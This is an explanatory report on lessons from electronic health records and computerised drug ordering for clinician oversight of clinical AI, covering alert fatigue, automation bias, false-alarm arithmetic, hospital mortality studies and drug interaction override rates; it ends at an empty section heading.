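# Lessons from electronic health records for overseeing clinical AI

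## Health records, decision support and who checks whom

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patients' records and that clinicians use to write notes and orders. It holds structured entries, such as numerical lab results, but most of its content is free-text notes. Only a small fraction of US hospitals had an EHR in 2009. By 2019 nearly all of them did, and the review *Recent Advances in AI and GenAI for Health Informatics* ranks this as the most significant technological shift in health care over the last decade and a half. President Obama told Congress in February 2009 that electronic records and other new technology would "reduce errors, bring down costs, ensure privacy and save lives". Perez (2026) compares that promise with the results in *AI, the healthcare industry's private-sector-led revolution*, noting that adoption became almost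 universal, but new kinds of medication error appeared, many systems could not exchange data, and doctors burned out.

Hospitals are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) tools to electronic health records. Some make predictions, such as which inpatients will get worse. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read notes and write advice, notes or messages. The usual safeguard is clinician review, in which a clinician must approve an AI output before it affects a patient. Clinicians have used much simpler advisory software since the 1990s, so researchers know a good deal about how clinicians respond to its output. How far that experience applies to AI is disputed.

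### One prescription, from doctor to nurse

Heparin is a drug that keeps blood from clotting. Too large a dose causes bleeding and too small a dose lets clots form, so doctors must set the dose by body weight and hospital staff must keep testing how well the patient's blood clots. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), divides a drug's route to the patient into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration.

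When prescriptions are written on paper, the doctor writes down the drug, the dose, how often to give it and for how long. A clerk reads the handwriting and copies it out. The pharmacist looks for allergies and for clashes with the patient's other drugs, then releases the right quantity. A nurse gives the drug to the right patient at the right time. Someone can make a mistake at each handover, but someone else also has a chance to notice it.

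Computerised order entry is the part of the EHR where clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments on screen. For example, a doctor picks heparin from a list, and the pharmacist receives the order as entered, with no handwriting to misread. At the bedside, the nurse can scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug, and the program compares both with the order.

Software can warn at every one of these points. Software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice or warnings is called decision support, and it may run on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. With a fixed rule, the simplest case, the program compares the heparin order with the allergies, weight and current drugs in the record when the doctor signs it. If the patient already takes another blood thinner, a warning called an alert appears. The clinician must answer an interruptive alert before continuing,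 while a hard stop blocks the order altogether. The pharmacist may see a similar alert a few minutes later, the nurse may see one if the barcodes do not match, and the doctor may get another the next morning if the clotting test comes back out of range. The rule can use only what someone has entered in the right field, so it will miss last year's stomach bleed if a colleague described it only in a note.

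A medication error is a mistake anywhere between the order and the patient. An adverse drug event is harm that a patient suffers from a drug, whether or not anyone made a mistake. If a doctor orders the wrong heparin dose and a pharmacist catches it, an error has occurred but the patient is unharmed. Software can therefore prevent many errors without much reducing the number of injured patients. PSNet gives the usual estimate that about half of adverse drug events are preventable, so even perfect ordering software could prevent at most about half of them.

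### The reversal

Older decision support checks the clinician's work. The doctor enters a plan, and the program compares it with a rule and usually raises no alert. When clinicians review AI, the software first produces a draft, a risk score or a diagnosis, and the clinician checks it against the patient. AHRQ describes the clinician's role as changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", with the clinician as the last check before the AI's output affects the patient.

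A failed check has different consequences depending on whether the software is checking the doctor or the doctor is checking the software. If a doctor ignores a correct heparin warning, the patient gets the order the doctor would have written without the software, so the software hasn't added an error. But when a doctor approves a faulty AI draft without reading it properly, an error made by the software reaches the patient.

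Overriding an AI tool can also be harder than dismissing a drug warning, which usually takes a click. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. It is easier for the doctor to agree with the tool, even though that may mean a needless biopsy, because disagreeing means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the tool turns out to be right.

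The reversal is only partial, because an alert is a software output and a doctor who reads one has to decide whether it is right for the patient. In that narrow sense, clinicians have reviewed software many times a day for decades, which is why experience with electronic health records is relevant to AI. Predictive models fall somewhere between software checking clinicians and clinicians checking software. A warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can appear when no one has ordered anything, and staff must decide whether to believe it.

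An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert or a recommendation, and it may be a good decision. Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention to warnings because they have seen many that do not matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and a study of primary care in the US veterans' health system in which clinicians received over 100 alerts a day. Most alerts from ordering systems have no clinical consequence, so ignoring them is usually correct, but clinicians who get used to doing so may also ignore the few that matter. Clinicians override most drug warnings, including severe ones.

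A high override rate does not necessarily indicate alert fatigue, although much of the literature reads it that way. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, and that one used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three of the 22 reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although those alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. That pattern fits poor design or misjudged severity better than fatigue, and a hospital that responded by cutting the number of alerts might remove some that it needed. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses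 from an established baseline. The reviews suggest that few hospitals could produce that figure today.

The characteristic failure of clinician review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workloads make it worse, yet hospitals often buy AI to relieve those conditions. A clinician who reads every draft carefully may save little time. AHRQ treats poor monitoring of a highly reliable system as a related problem, called automation complacency. It also describes the opposite failure, in which clinicians distrust a good tool and leave it unused.

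Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, and they think this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The law article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) likewise observes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the individual clinician. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that clinician review is a more symbolic than real safeguard, because time pressure and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval. These critics' arguments do not settle how often reviewers miss errors, which requires experiments.

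### The arithmetic of false alarms

Whether an alert deserves attention depends partly on three measures of the software's accuracy that the screen does not show. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom the software raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

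Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Of the 980 patients without the condition, it correctly passes over 882 and wrongly flags 98.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

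The positive predictive value is 16 divided by 114, or 14%. Six alerts in seven are false, from software that sounds rather good on paper. The general formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Most of the alerts are false mainly because the condition is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same software would raise 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% would be right. Raising sensitivity hardly helps, because even if the software caught all 20 patients, only 17% of its alerts would be right. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% helps much more, cutting false alerts from 98 to about 10 and increasing the positive predictive value to 62%.

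A doctor who dismissed all 114 alerts in the original example would be right 98 times, but she would also dismiss the alerts for 16 patients who were sick. An override rate of 86% doesn't by itself show whether staff are checking alerts carefully. Staff would reach that rate if they rejected exactly the false alerts, or if they had stopped reading the alerts and acted on a random one in seven.

The same arithmetic applies when a clinician checks an AI system's work. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 drafts, 20 of them with a serious mistake. If the clinician catches 80% of the bad drafts, she stops 16 and lets 4 through. If she also objects to 10% of the good ones, she rewrites 98 drafts unnecessarily. But a person's detection rate isn't fixed, as a program's might be. She will see on average 49 sound drafts for each faulty one, and AHRQ warns that people grow less vigilant when a system rarely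 errs. This complacency differs from alert fatigue, which comes from software that is usually wrong. A more accurate AI sends the clinician fewer mistakes, but may also make her worse at spotting those that remain.

### How many hospitals use AI

The latest national count comes from a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Predictive AI estimates the likelihood of an outcome such as a fall or a readmission, while generative AI produces new text, images or audio. They found that 61% of hospitals used generative AI within the EHR and 57% used predictive AI within it. When tools outside the EHR were also counted, 77% used generative AI, 69% used predictive AI and 81% used at least one.

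*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found generative AI inside the EHR at 31.5% of hospitals a year earlier. The comparable later figure is the 61%, so use inside the record nearly doubled in a year. The 2026 paper reports that use more than doubled, but it compares the 31.5% with the 77%, which includes tools outside the EHR. The trend for predictive AI is harder to read. Richwine and colleagues cite 71% of hospitals with predictive AI inside the EHR in 2024, well above their own 57% for 2025. Some answers may have moved to the 2025 questionnaire's separate question about AI outside the EHR, since hospitals probably did not switch off that many models.

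Ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the note, was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Predicting risks for inpatients followed at 70%. Hospitals also used AI for clinical decision support (54%), to draft messages to patients (42%) and to recommend treatments (41%). These figures count hospitals that have a tool and don't measure how many clinicians use it. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed doctors directly and found that over 80% of those who answered use AI in their work, double the share in 2023, mostly for documentation and summaries.

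Testing has not kept up with use at every hospital. Everson and colleagues found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models in 2024 had evaluated most or all of them locally for accuracy and bias and had monitored them after launch. A third had done none of these checks for most of their models. In those hospitals, the clinician using a model may be the only local check on it.

### Does the EHR experience predict anything about AI?

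In *Déjà Vu?*, Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that the lessons of electronic health records (EHRs) apply to clinical AI, within limits. From their own experience and the published literature, they draw five lessons for organisations that deploy AI: respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, ready the workforce, and build for the long term. They also note that the regulatory and legislative context has changed since EHRs were introduced, that the workforce has less capacity to absorb new work, and that the pace is faster. The last two differences make oversight harder, because a tired workforce with less time to adapt is poorly placed to take on a new checking duty. Richwine and colleagues report that generative AI has spread faster than EHRs did even in the years of large federal incentives. The five lessons are sensible but too general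 to establish, for example, how many AI drafts a doctor can safely review in an hour.

Perez expects market competition to give AI better prospects than EHRs had, because private investors are funding the AI boom, whereas the US government subsidised EHRs, at a cost of $36 billion by one estimate. Buyers in a competitive market can reject products they dislike, but it is less clear that they will reject products whose errors nobody notices. Perez also acknowledges that the value of AI in health care is unproven.

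Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), blames the problems with electronic health records on inflated expectations and unchanged ways of working. Speaking to the health-policy podcast Tradeoffs about his 2026 book *A Giant Leap*, he said hospitals had bought "big digital storage cabinets" and expected intelligence from them, though much of the useful information was in narrative notes that no program could interpret. They also expected immediate results. In his view, the gains come only after an organisation redesigns its work around the technology, which often takes a decade or two. Until recently UCSF had 10 or 20 people to analyse its data, in an organisation of perhaps 30,000, while the Atlanta Braves baseball club, where his son works, has about 20 in a staff of 500.

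Wachter is still hopeful about AI, because it can do things that earlier tools could not and because hospitals can no longer afford, or even find, the extra staff they once used to solve problems. He also thinks the decision to start with note-writing shows some learning from the EHR years, since doctors like this modest use and it can build trust before anyone tries something riskier. His doubts are mostly about incentives. He said decision support could steer a doctor from a $20,000 cancer drug to an equally good one at $2,000, or a hospital that earns more from the expensive drug could have the software favor it. His explanation of the past is plausible but hard to test early, because a slow start would look the same whether or not the redesign was coming.

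Much depends on which causes of the earlier disappointment the new technology removes. Software that can interpret a note removes one of them, but it does not by itself help a doctor who has too many patients and too little time to read what the software has written. Wachter seems to accept both points. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), a commentary, warned against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe and proposed design changes to support that watchfulness.

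## Computerised drug ordering in five hospitals

Much of the early evidence for computerised order entry came from one hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston, which wrote its own software. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and Cullen (1998) counted medication errors in six of the hospital's units for six months before doctors began ordering on screen and nine months afterwards. They focused on serious errors that reached the patient and either caused an injury or could have. These fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days.

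Injuries from drug errors (preventable adverse drug events) fell much less, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, a 17% drop that could easily be chance (P = 0.37). Errors that reached a patient without doing harm fell from 5.99 to 0.98, which accounts for 86% of the total improvement. Injuries were almost as common as these harmless errors at the start, so rarity alone does not explain their smaller drop. The software may have been best at preventing the kinds of errors that seldom injure patients.

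Three years later, Kaushal and Bates (2001) reviewed the field in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* and found no study with a clear fall in harm to patients. A second Brigham study came closest. Preventable injuries fell from five to two, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. In that study, the screen layout for ordering potassium chloride at first increased the number of dangerous orders, which staff caught before they reached patients. AHRQ PSNet summarises a later study of hospitalised children in which fewer serious errors reached patients but injuries did not fall. Kaushal and Bates also doubted that the Brigham's results would carry over to hospitals that bought a product off the shelf and were less committed to it.

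### How the screen made errors likelier in Philadelphia

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) were interviewing junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia about stress and prescribing errors when they found that the order-entry software might be a cause. The hospital had used TDS, a commercial order-entry system, since 1997. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* draws on 32 one-to-one interviews with doctors, nurses, pharmacists and managers, five focus groups, and observation of staff at work. The researchers then surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs on screen.

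They identified 22 ways in which the software made errors more likely. Ten arose because information was scattered across systems that did not share data, and twelve because the screens and their rules did not fit the way staff worked.

One problem concerned doses. Suppose that the usual dose of a drug is 20 or 30 mg, but the pharmacy stocks it in 10 mg units for purchasing and storage reasons. The ordering screen accurately shows the units in stock, not the recommended doses. A doctor who rarely prescribes the drug sees 10 mg, takes it for the lowest effective dose and orders it, so the patient gets half or a third of the usual amount. In the survey, 73% of the junior doctors had used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug in the previous three months.

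The system also led to double doses, because doctors had to order a new dose and cancel the old one separately. If a doctor ordered a drug every six hours instead of every eight, the old order stayed active until she found and cancelled it. If she missed it, the patient could receive both. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and just over half of the doctors said that this scattered display had delayed them in cancelling a drug by at least several hours.

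Antibiotics could also stop by accident. Approval for an antibiotic usually lasted three days, and on the second day a reminder sticker went onto the patient's paper chart. Doctors now worked mainly from the electronic chart, which showed no reminder, so they missed the sticker and the order lapsed. Some gaps continued indefinitely because nobody knew whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose. In the survey, 83% of respondents had seen an unintended gap in antibiotics.

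The allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, so acting on one meant cancelling the order and starting again. Junior doctors said that this encouraged them to rely on the pharmacists for allergy checks. The pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, but nobody had decided that the doctors should check less.

Critics quickly objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at only one hospital, which no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). Even AHRQ, which had funded the study, cautioned against applying the findings to the whole industry. TDS had at one time held as much as 60% of the market, which weakens the objection about its age. A more serious problem, which Koppel and colleagues acknowledged, is that they did not compare the system with paper ordering, and they asked doctors about the risk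 of error without counting injuries. They also overstate the survey results in their abstract, where they write that three quarters of the doctors observed each risk. In the paper's own table, the share ranges from about half to about nine in ten. The study is good evidence of how order entry can cause errors, but it cannot show whether the hospital was safer before it adopted the system.

For *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), pharmacists reviewed 2,522 reports of medication errors at the ordering stage from six sites. They judged that order entry had contributed to 171 of the errors and that better software might have prevented another 1,137. Among errors that someone noticed and reported, the software therefore failed to help much more often than it caused harm.

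### More deaths in Pittsburgh

In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial order entry system from Cerner over six days. Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, looked back at children transferred there from other hospitals, comparing the 13 months before the change with the five months after. Mortality rose from 2.80% to 6.57%. After adjustment for other factors, including how ill the children were, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

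According to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), an earlier study at the same hospital found a significant improvement in adverse drug events after the installation. Both findings can be true, because software can stop wrong drugs from reaching patients and also delay the drugs they need.

The explanation Han and colleagues proposed is mostly about delays. Staff could not enter orders for a child who was still on the way, because the child was not yet registered. Once the child arrived, the doctor had to enter orders one by one, because there were no working order sets, which let a doctor order everything for a common emergency at once. A nurse then had to activate the orders, and a pharmacist had to review and process them before the nurse could get the drug. The hospital had also centralised its pharmacy. Carr and First (2014) note in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric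 mortality* that drugs now came from there instead of the bedside. Doctors and nurses were also spending time at computers, which sometimes seemed to freeze, when previously they would have been watching the patient.

Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports, quoting the researchers, that patients had generally received antibiotics and other drugs within approved time limits before the change. Afterwards, fewer than half received critical antibiotics, or the infusions that support blood pressure, in time. Several of the new steps were safety checks, and the delay might not have mattered on an ordinary ward, but children in intensive care have less time to spare.

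Han and colleagues accepted that their before-and-after comparison could not establish cause. It cannot separate the software's effects from those of other changes in October 2002, including the move to a central pharmacy. The period after the change was only five months, when staff were least practised with the software. Those months also ran through the winter, while the earlier period covered more than a full year, although the association held when the researchers compared matching five-month periods. The study covered only transferred children, who were unusually dependent on fast treatment.

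In a commentary, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) called the paper courageous and a compelling account of implementation problems. That seems fair. The rise in deaths was large and the delays were real, but the study cannot separate the effects of the product from the effects of how the hospital introduced it.

### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle's children's hospital installed the same product about a year later, after leaders from the two hospitals had worked through what went wrong in Pittsburgh. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes how the Seattle hospital prepared standard order sets to make ordering quicker and kept a way to obtain drugs outside the software in an emergency. The hospital also stressed that doctors and nurses should keep talking face to face.

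Mortality in Seattle's 20-bed children's intensive care unit was 4.22% in the 13 months before computerised ordering and 3.46% in the 13 months after. Among children transported from other hospitals, it fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Neither fall was statistically significant, and with only 284 transported children, Del Beccaro and colleagues could not have ruled out a modest effect in either direction. They found no sign of a rise like Pittsburgh's, even in the first five months.

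However, the two groups of transferred children were not alike. Before either hospital changed its software, those in Seattle died at more than three times the rate of those in Pittsburgh. In *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates* (2006), seven specialists in order entry judged the studies "almost non-comparable" because of differences in design and implementation. They thought results often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. Seattle's experience therefore shows that the product could be installed without a rise in deaths, but not which of the hospital's precautions mattered.

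Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital switched on a locally modified commercial system in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues compared about 80,000 discharges from the years before with about 17,000 from the 18 months after. Adjusted mortality across the hospital fell by 20%, which they estimated as 36 fewer deaths. This was the first study to link order entry to a statistically significant fall in hospital-wide mortality, although the result was barely significant, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 40%.

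Longhurst's design has the same weakness as Han's. A hospital that was already improving would show fewer deaths after any date it chose to test. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* notes that mortality at Stanford had already dropped once, after the hospital introduced rapid response teams in 2005. Stanford's own announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), acknowledges that other initiatives may have contributed. Readers who accept that software caused the Stanford result have little reason to dismiss the Pittsburgh result because of its design alone.

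Speed of installation does not clearly separate the hospitals either. Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* describes Stanford's switch as "big-bang", with everything changing at once. But Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's team prepared by drawing heavily on the experience of children's hospitals that already used Cerner's order entry. It also reports that Pittsburgh later found the causes of its rise in deaths and reversed the increase.

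The clearest difference is how quickly urgent drugs reached patients. They arrived later in Pittsburgh. Merrill's *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates* reports that the time from order to administration improved by 20% at Stanford, and Seattle kept an emergency route that bypassed the software. Delay is the best available explanation for the opposite results, although three before-and-after studies can't confirm it.

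### Testing the software with invented patients

Mortality studies need thousands of patients and still leave the cause of any change in deaths uncertain. The Leapfrog Group, which large employers set up to press hospitals on safety, uses a more direct test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders and check whether an alert appears.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and test results, and staff enter them in its EHR as if they had been admitted. A clinician then places the test's drug orders and records whether each one triggers an alert, a hard stop or nothing. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed someone. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that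 produce the correct warning or block. Leapfrog also includes safe orders, and it disqualifies hospitals that report alerts on too many of them or take more than six hours to finish the test.

Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. Basic checks include comparing an order with the patient's allergies or other drugs. Advanced checks also need facts such as the patient's age, diagnoses or laboratory results.

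| Average share of dangerous orders detected | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug against allergies (basic) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug against diagnoses (advanced) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After nine years of improvement, the average hospital's software still missed about a third of orders that could seriously harm a patient. The national figure may well have been worse, because the test was voluntary and safety-minded hospitals were probably more likely to take it. The number of hospitals tested also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the improvement was not measured in a fixed group of hospitals.

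The hospital gets credit when the alert appears, even if a busy doctor with alert fatigue would dismiss it and place the order anyway. Higher scores are associated with fewer injuries, but the link looks too strong to be causal. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which preventable drug injuries were 43% lower for every 5% increase in score. If higher scores had caused that difference, the rise in scores between 2009 and 2018 should have cut such injuries by well over half, yet Classen and colleagues still described medication safety problems as unacceptably common. Hospitals that score well may be safer in other ways too.

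Scores varied widely between hospitals, and the choice of EHR vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation. Each of the leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. Co and colleagues investigated whether the way hospitals set up their software was the cause. Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules that hospitals connect to their EHR, scored 94% when they tested it with every alert switched on. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019, and individual scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%. The full database caught every test order for drugs that are risky in old age, while the average hospital caught 22%.

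Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in attributing the problem to its customers' settings. But other evidence also points to the settings. In 2024, scores within one group of 16 hospitals ranged from 26% to 89%, although all of them used the same EHR and drug database. Hospitals cannot realistically aim for 94%, since few doctors would tolerate every possible alert. Hospitals turn alerts off partly to spare their staff, and some warnings fail because nobody has recorded the relevant fact, such as a pregnancy.

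Public reporting seems to help a little. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, compared hospitals that scored just under 50% in 2017, and so missed Leapfrog's top public rating, with hospitals that scored just over 50%. By the next year, the lower-scoring group had improved by 8.44 percentage points more (the confidence interval ran from almost zero to nearly 17 points), with the clear gains in basic checks.

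TechTarget's *Leapfrog* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met the order entry standard in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. Under Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through the software and show that it raises alerts for at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. A hospital can therefore meet the standard even if its software misses up to 40% of those errors.

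Co and colleagues expect AI-based decision support to vary even more between hospitals than fixed rules do, because it also depends on local data and its performance can drift as those data change. They recommend testing AI tools for drug ordering the same way, in each hospital, at least once a year.

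## Drug interaction warnings and why doctors override them

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another the patient is taking. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. A warning about such a pair helps the patient only if the doctor changes the order or watches for the problem, but doctors usually override these warnings.

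### From the database to the screen

Most hospitals license a drug interaction database, such as Medi-Span or First Databank, instead of writing their own rules. The database company's editors list pairs of drugs that interact and grade each pair by severity. Only a few such companies supply most US hospitals, as Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues note in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and there is wide disagreement about which interactions count as major.

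The hospital chooses the lowest grade that will trigger an alert. When a doctor signs an order, the program pairs the new drug with every other active drug in the patient's record and looks up each pair in the database. If a pair is listed at or above the chosen grade, the program shows an alert, which may interrupt the doctor or just appear at the side of the screen.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of drugs. A patient on 5 drugs has 10 possible pairs, while a patient on 20 has 190. Many rules also check only the names of the two drugs, although an interaction may matter only above a certain dose, as with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, or only if the patient takes both drugs at around the same time. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, attributes some false alerts to fixed, broad time windows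 within which the program treats two prescriptions as a combination. In intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital, doctors saw warnings about two blood thinners when they switched a patient from one to the other, because the software still counted the first as active.

Vendors have kept weak warnings in their databases partly because they fear lawsuits. Hospitals can remove these warnings themselves, and Brigham and Women's had done so for years in the software it built in-house. When it moved to a commercial EHR in 2015, it lost that work and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

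### How often doctors override the alerts

Villa Zapata and colleagues collected 34 studies in which prescribers overrode between 55% and 98% of drug interaction alerts. The largest study covered more than 3 million alerts at ten US sites, and prescribers overrode 91% of them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025) and estimated a pooled rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%).

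A hospital cannot predict its own override rate from either average. In the 2024 analysis, practically all the variation in results came from real differences between the studies, not chance. Some of those differences were in how the studies counted overrides, since they did not share a definition. The studies also lasted from four days to 46 months and showed the alerts in different ways.

Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and 68% of interaction alerts alone. Most researchers take such numbers from computer logs, but for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. Those prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

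Many systems let doctors give a reason for overriding a warning. Common reasons are that the benefit outweighs the risk, that the patient has tolerated the combination before, and "will monitor". O'Sullivan and colleagues found that answers like "will monitor" provide little information about alert fatigue. A doctor may choose it because she is about to order a blood test, or because it is the quickest way to close the warning.

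### How often the doctors were right

To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's chart afterwards and compare the decision with written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending heavily on the type of alert. The table gives this share for three of the studies.

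| Type of alert | Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 96.5% | 92% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% | not studied |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 12% | 82% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% | 39% | 14.3% |
| Unsuitable for weak kidneys | 2.2% | 12% | 87.5% |

Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss allergy and duplicate-drug warnings. Many of the allergy warnings in intensive care were for acetaminophen (paracetamol), mostly because the patient's record listed an allergy to a pill that combined it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone.

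The intensive care figures come from Brigham and Women's after it changed its software. In an earlier study there, with the old software, only 27% of overrides of kidney alerts in intensive care were appropriate. The rise to 87.5% probably reflects a change in the alerts more than in the doctors. The hospital had tailored its old kidney rules closely to the patient, whereas about half of the overrides under the commercial rules concerned warnings of little clinical significance about potassium, magnesium and similar supplements. Doctors overrode 97% of the new kidney alerts, which might have looked reckless to anyone who didn't know that most of the overrides were appropriate.

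Reviewers' judgements have limits too, because each research team wrote its own criteria. Within each study, reviewers agreed closely, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers in the outpatient study in the table judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, while those in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% appropriate, even though their sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. That study covered primary care over the same three years and found the same override rate of 60%, so the difference in criteria must explain much of the gap.

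Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which drug injuries followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The difference was larger in the 2016–2017 intensive care study, with 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, although 52 of the 56 injuries could have had another cause, such as the illness itself. Overrides occasionally lead to disaster, as when a doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed alerts about a 39-fold overdose of an antibiotic.

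### Tired doctors or poor warnings

A hospital might make drug interaction warnings harder to dismiss if doctors are ignoring good ones. It should remove useless warnings, because making them harder to dismiss would only waste more time.

Ray and colleagues suggest testing for alert fatigue by comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigued doctors should dismiss all types at similar rates, because they have stopped distinguishing between them. At Brigham and Women's, intensive care prescribers overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of age alerts, which they could not have done if they had stopped reading the alerts. Most of the age alert overrides were inappropriate, but there were only 21 of these in the study.

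Other evidence fits alert fatigue better. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 584 prescribers who received kidney alerts over three years. The 40 who received more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode about 70% on average. Repeated exposure may have dulled the 40 prescribers' attention, or they may have treated more patients with long-standing kidney disease, for whom the same warning returns at every renewal. The most frequent overriders made only slightly worse decisions than the others. Reviewers approved just 29.4% of the sampled overrides across both groups, so the doctors needed help with these decisions whether or not they were fatigued.

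Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses, though they call the proposal hypothetical. The fall has to be sustained because a busy winter or a staff shortage can depress responses for a while. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, then check that the decline goes along with overload, distrust or desensitisation. This would be labour-intensive, since somebody has to keep judging overrides one chart at a time. In the intensive care study, two pharmacists independently assessed 2,448 overrides.

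### Fewer warnings, better sorted

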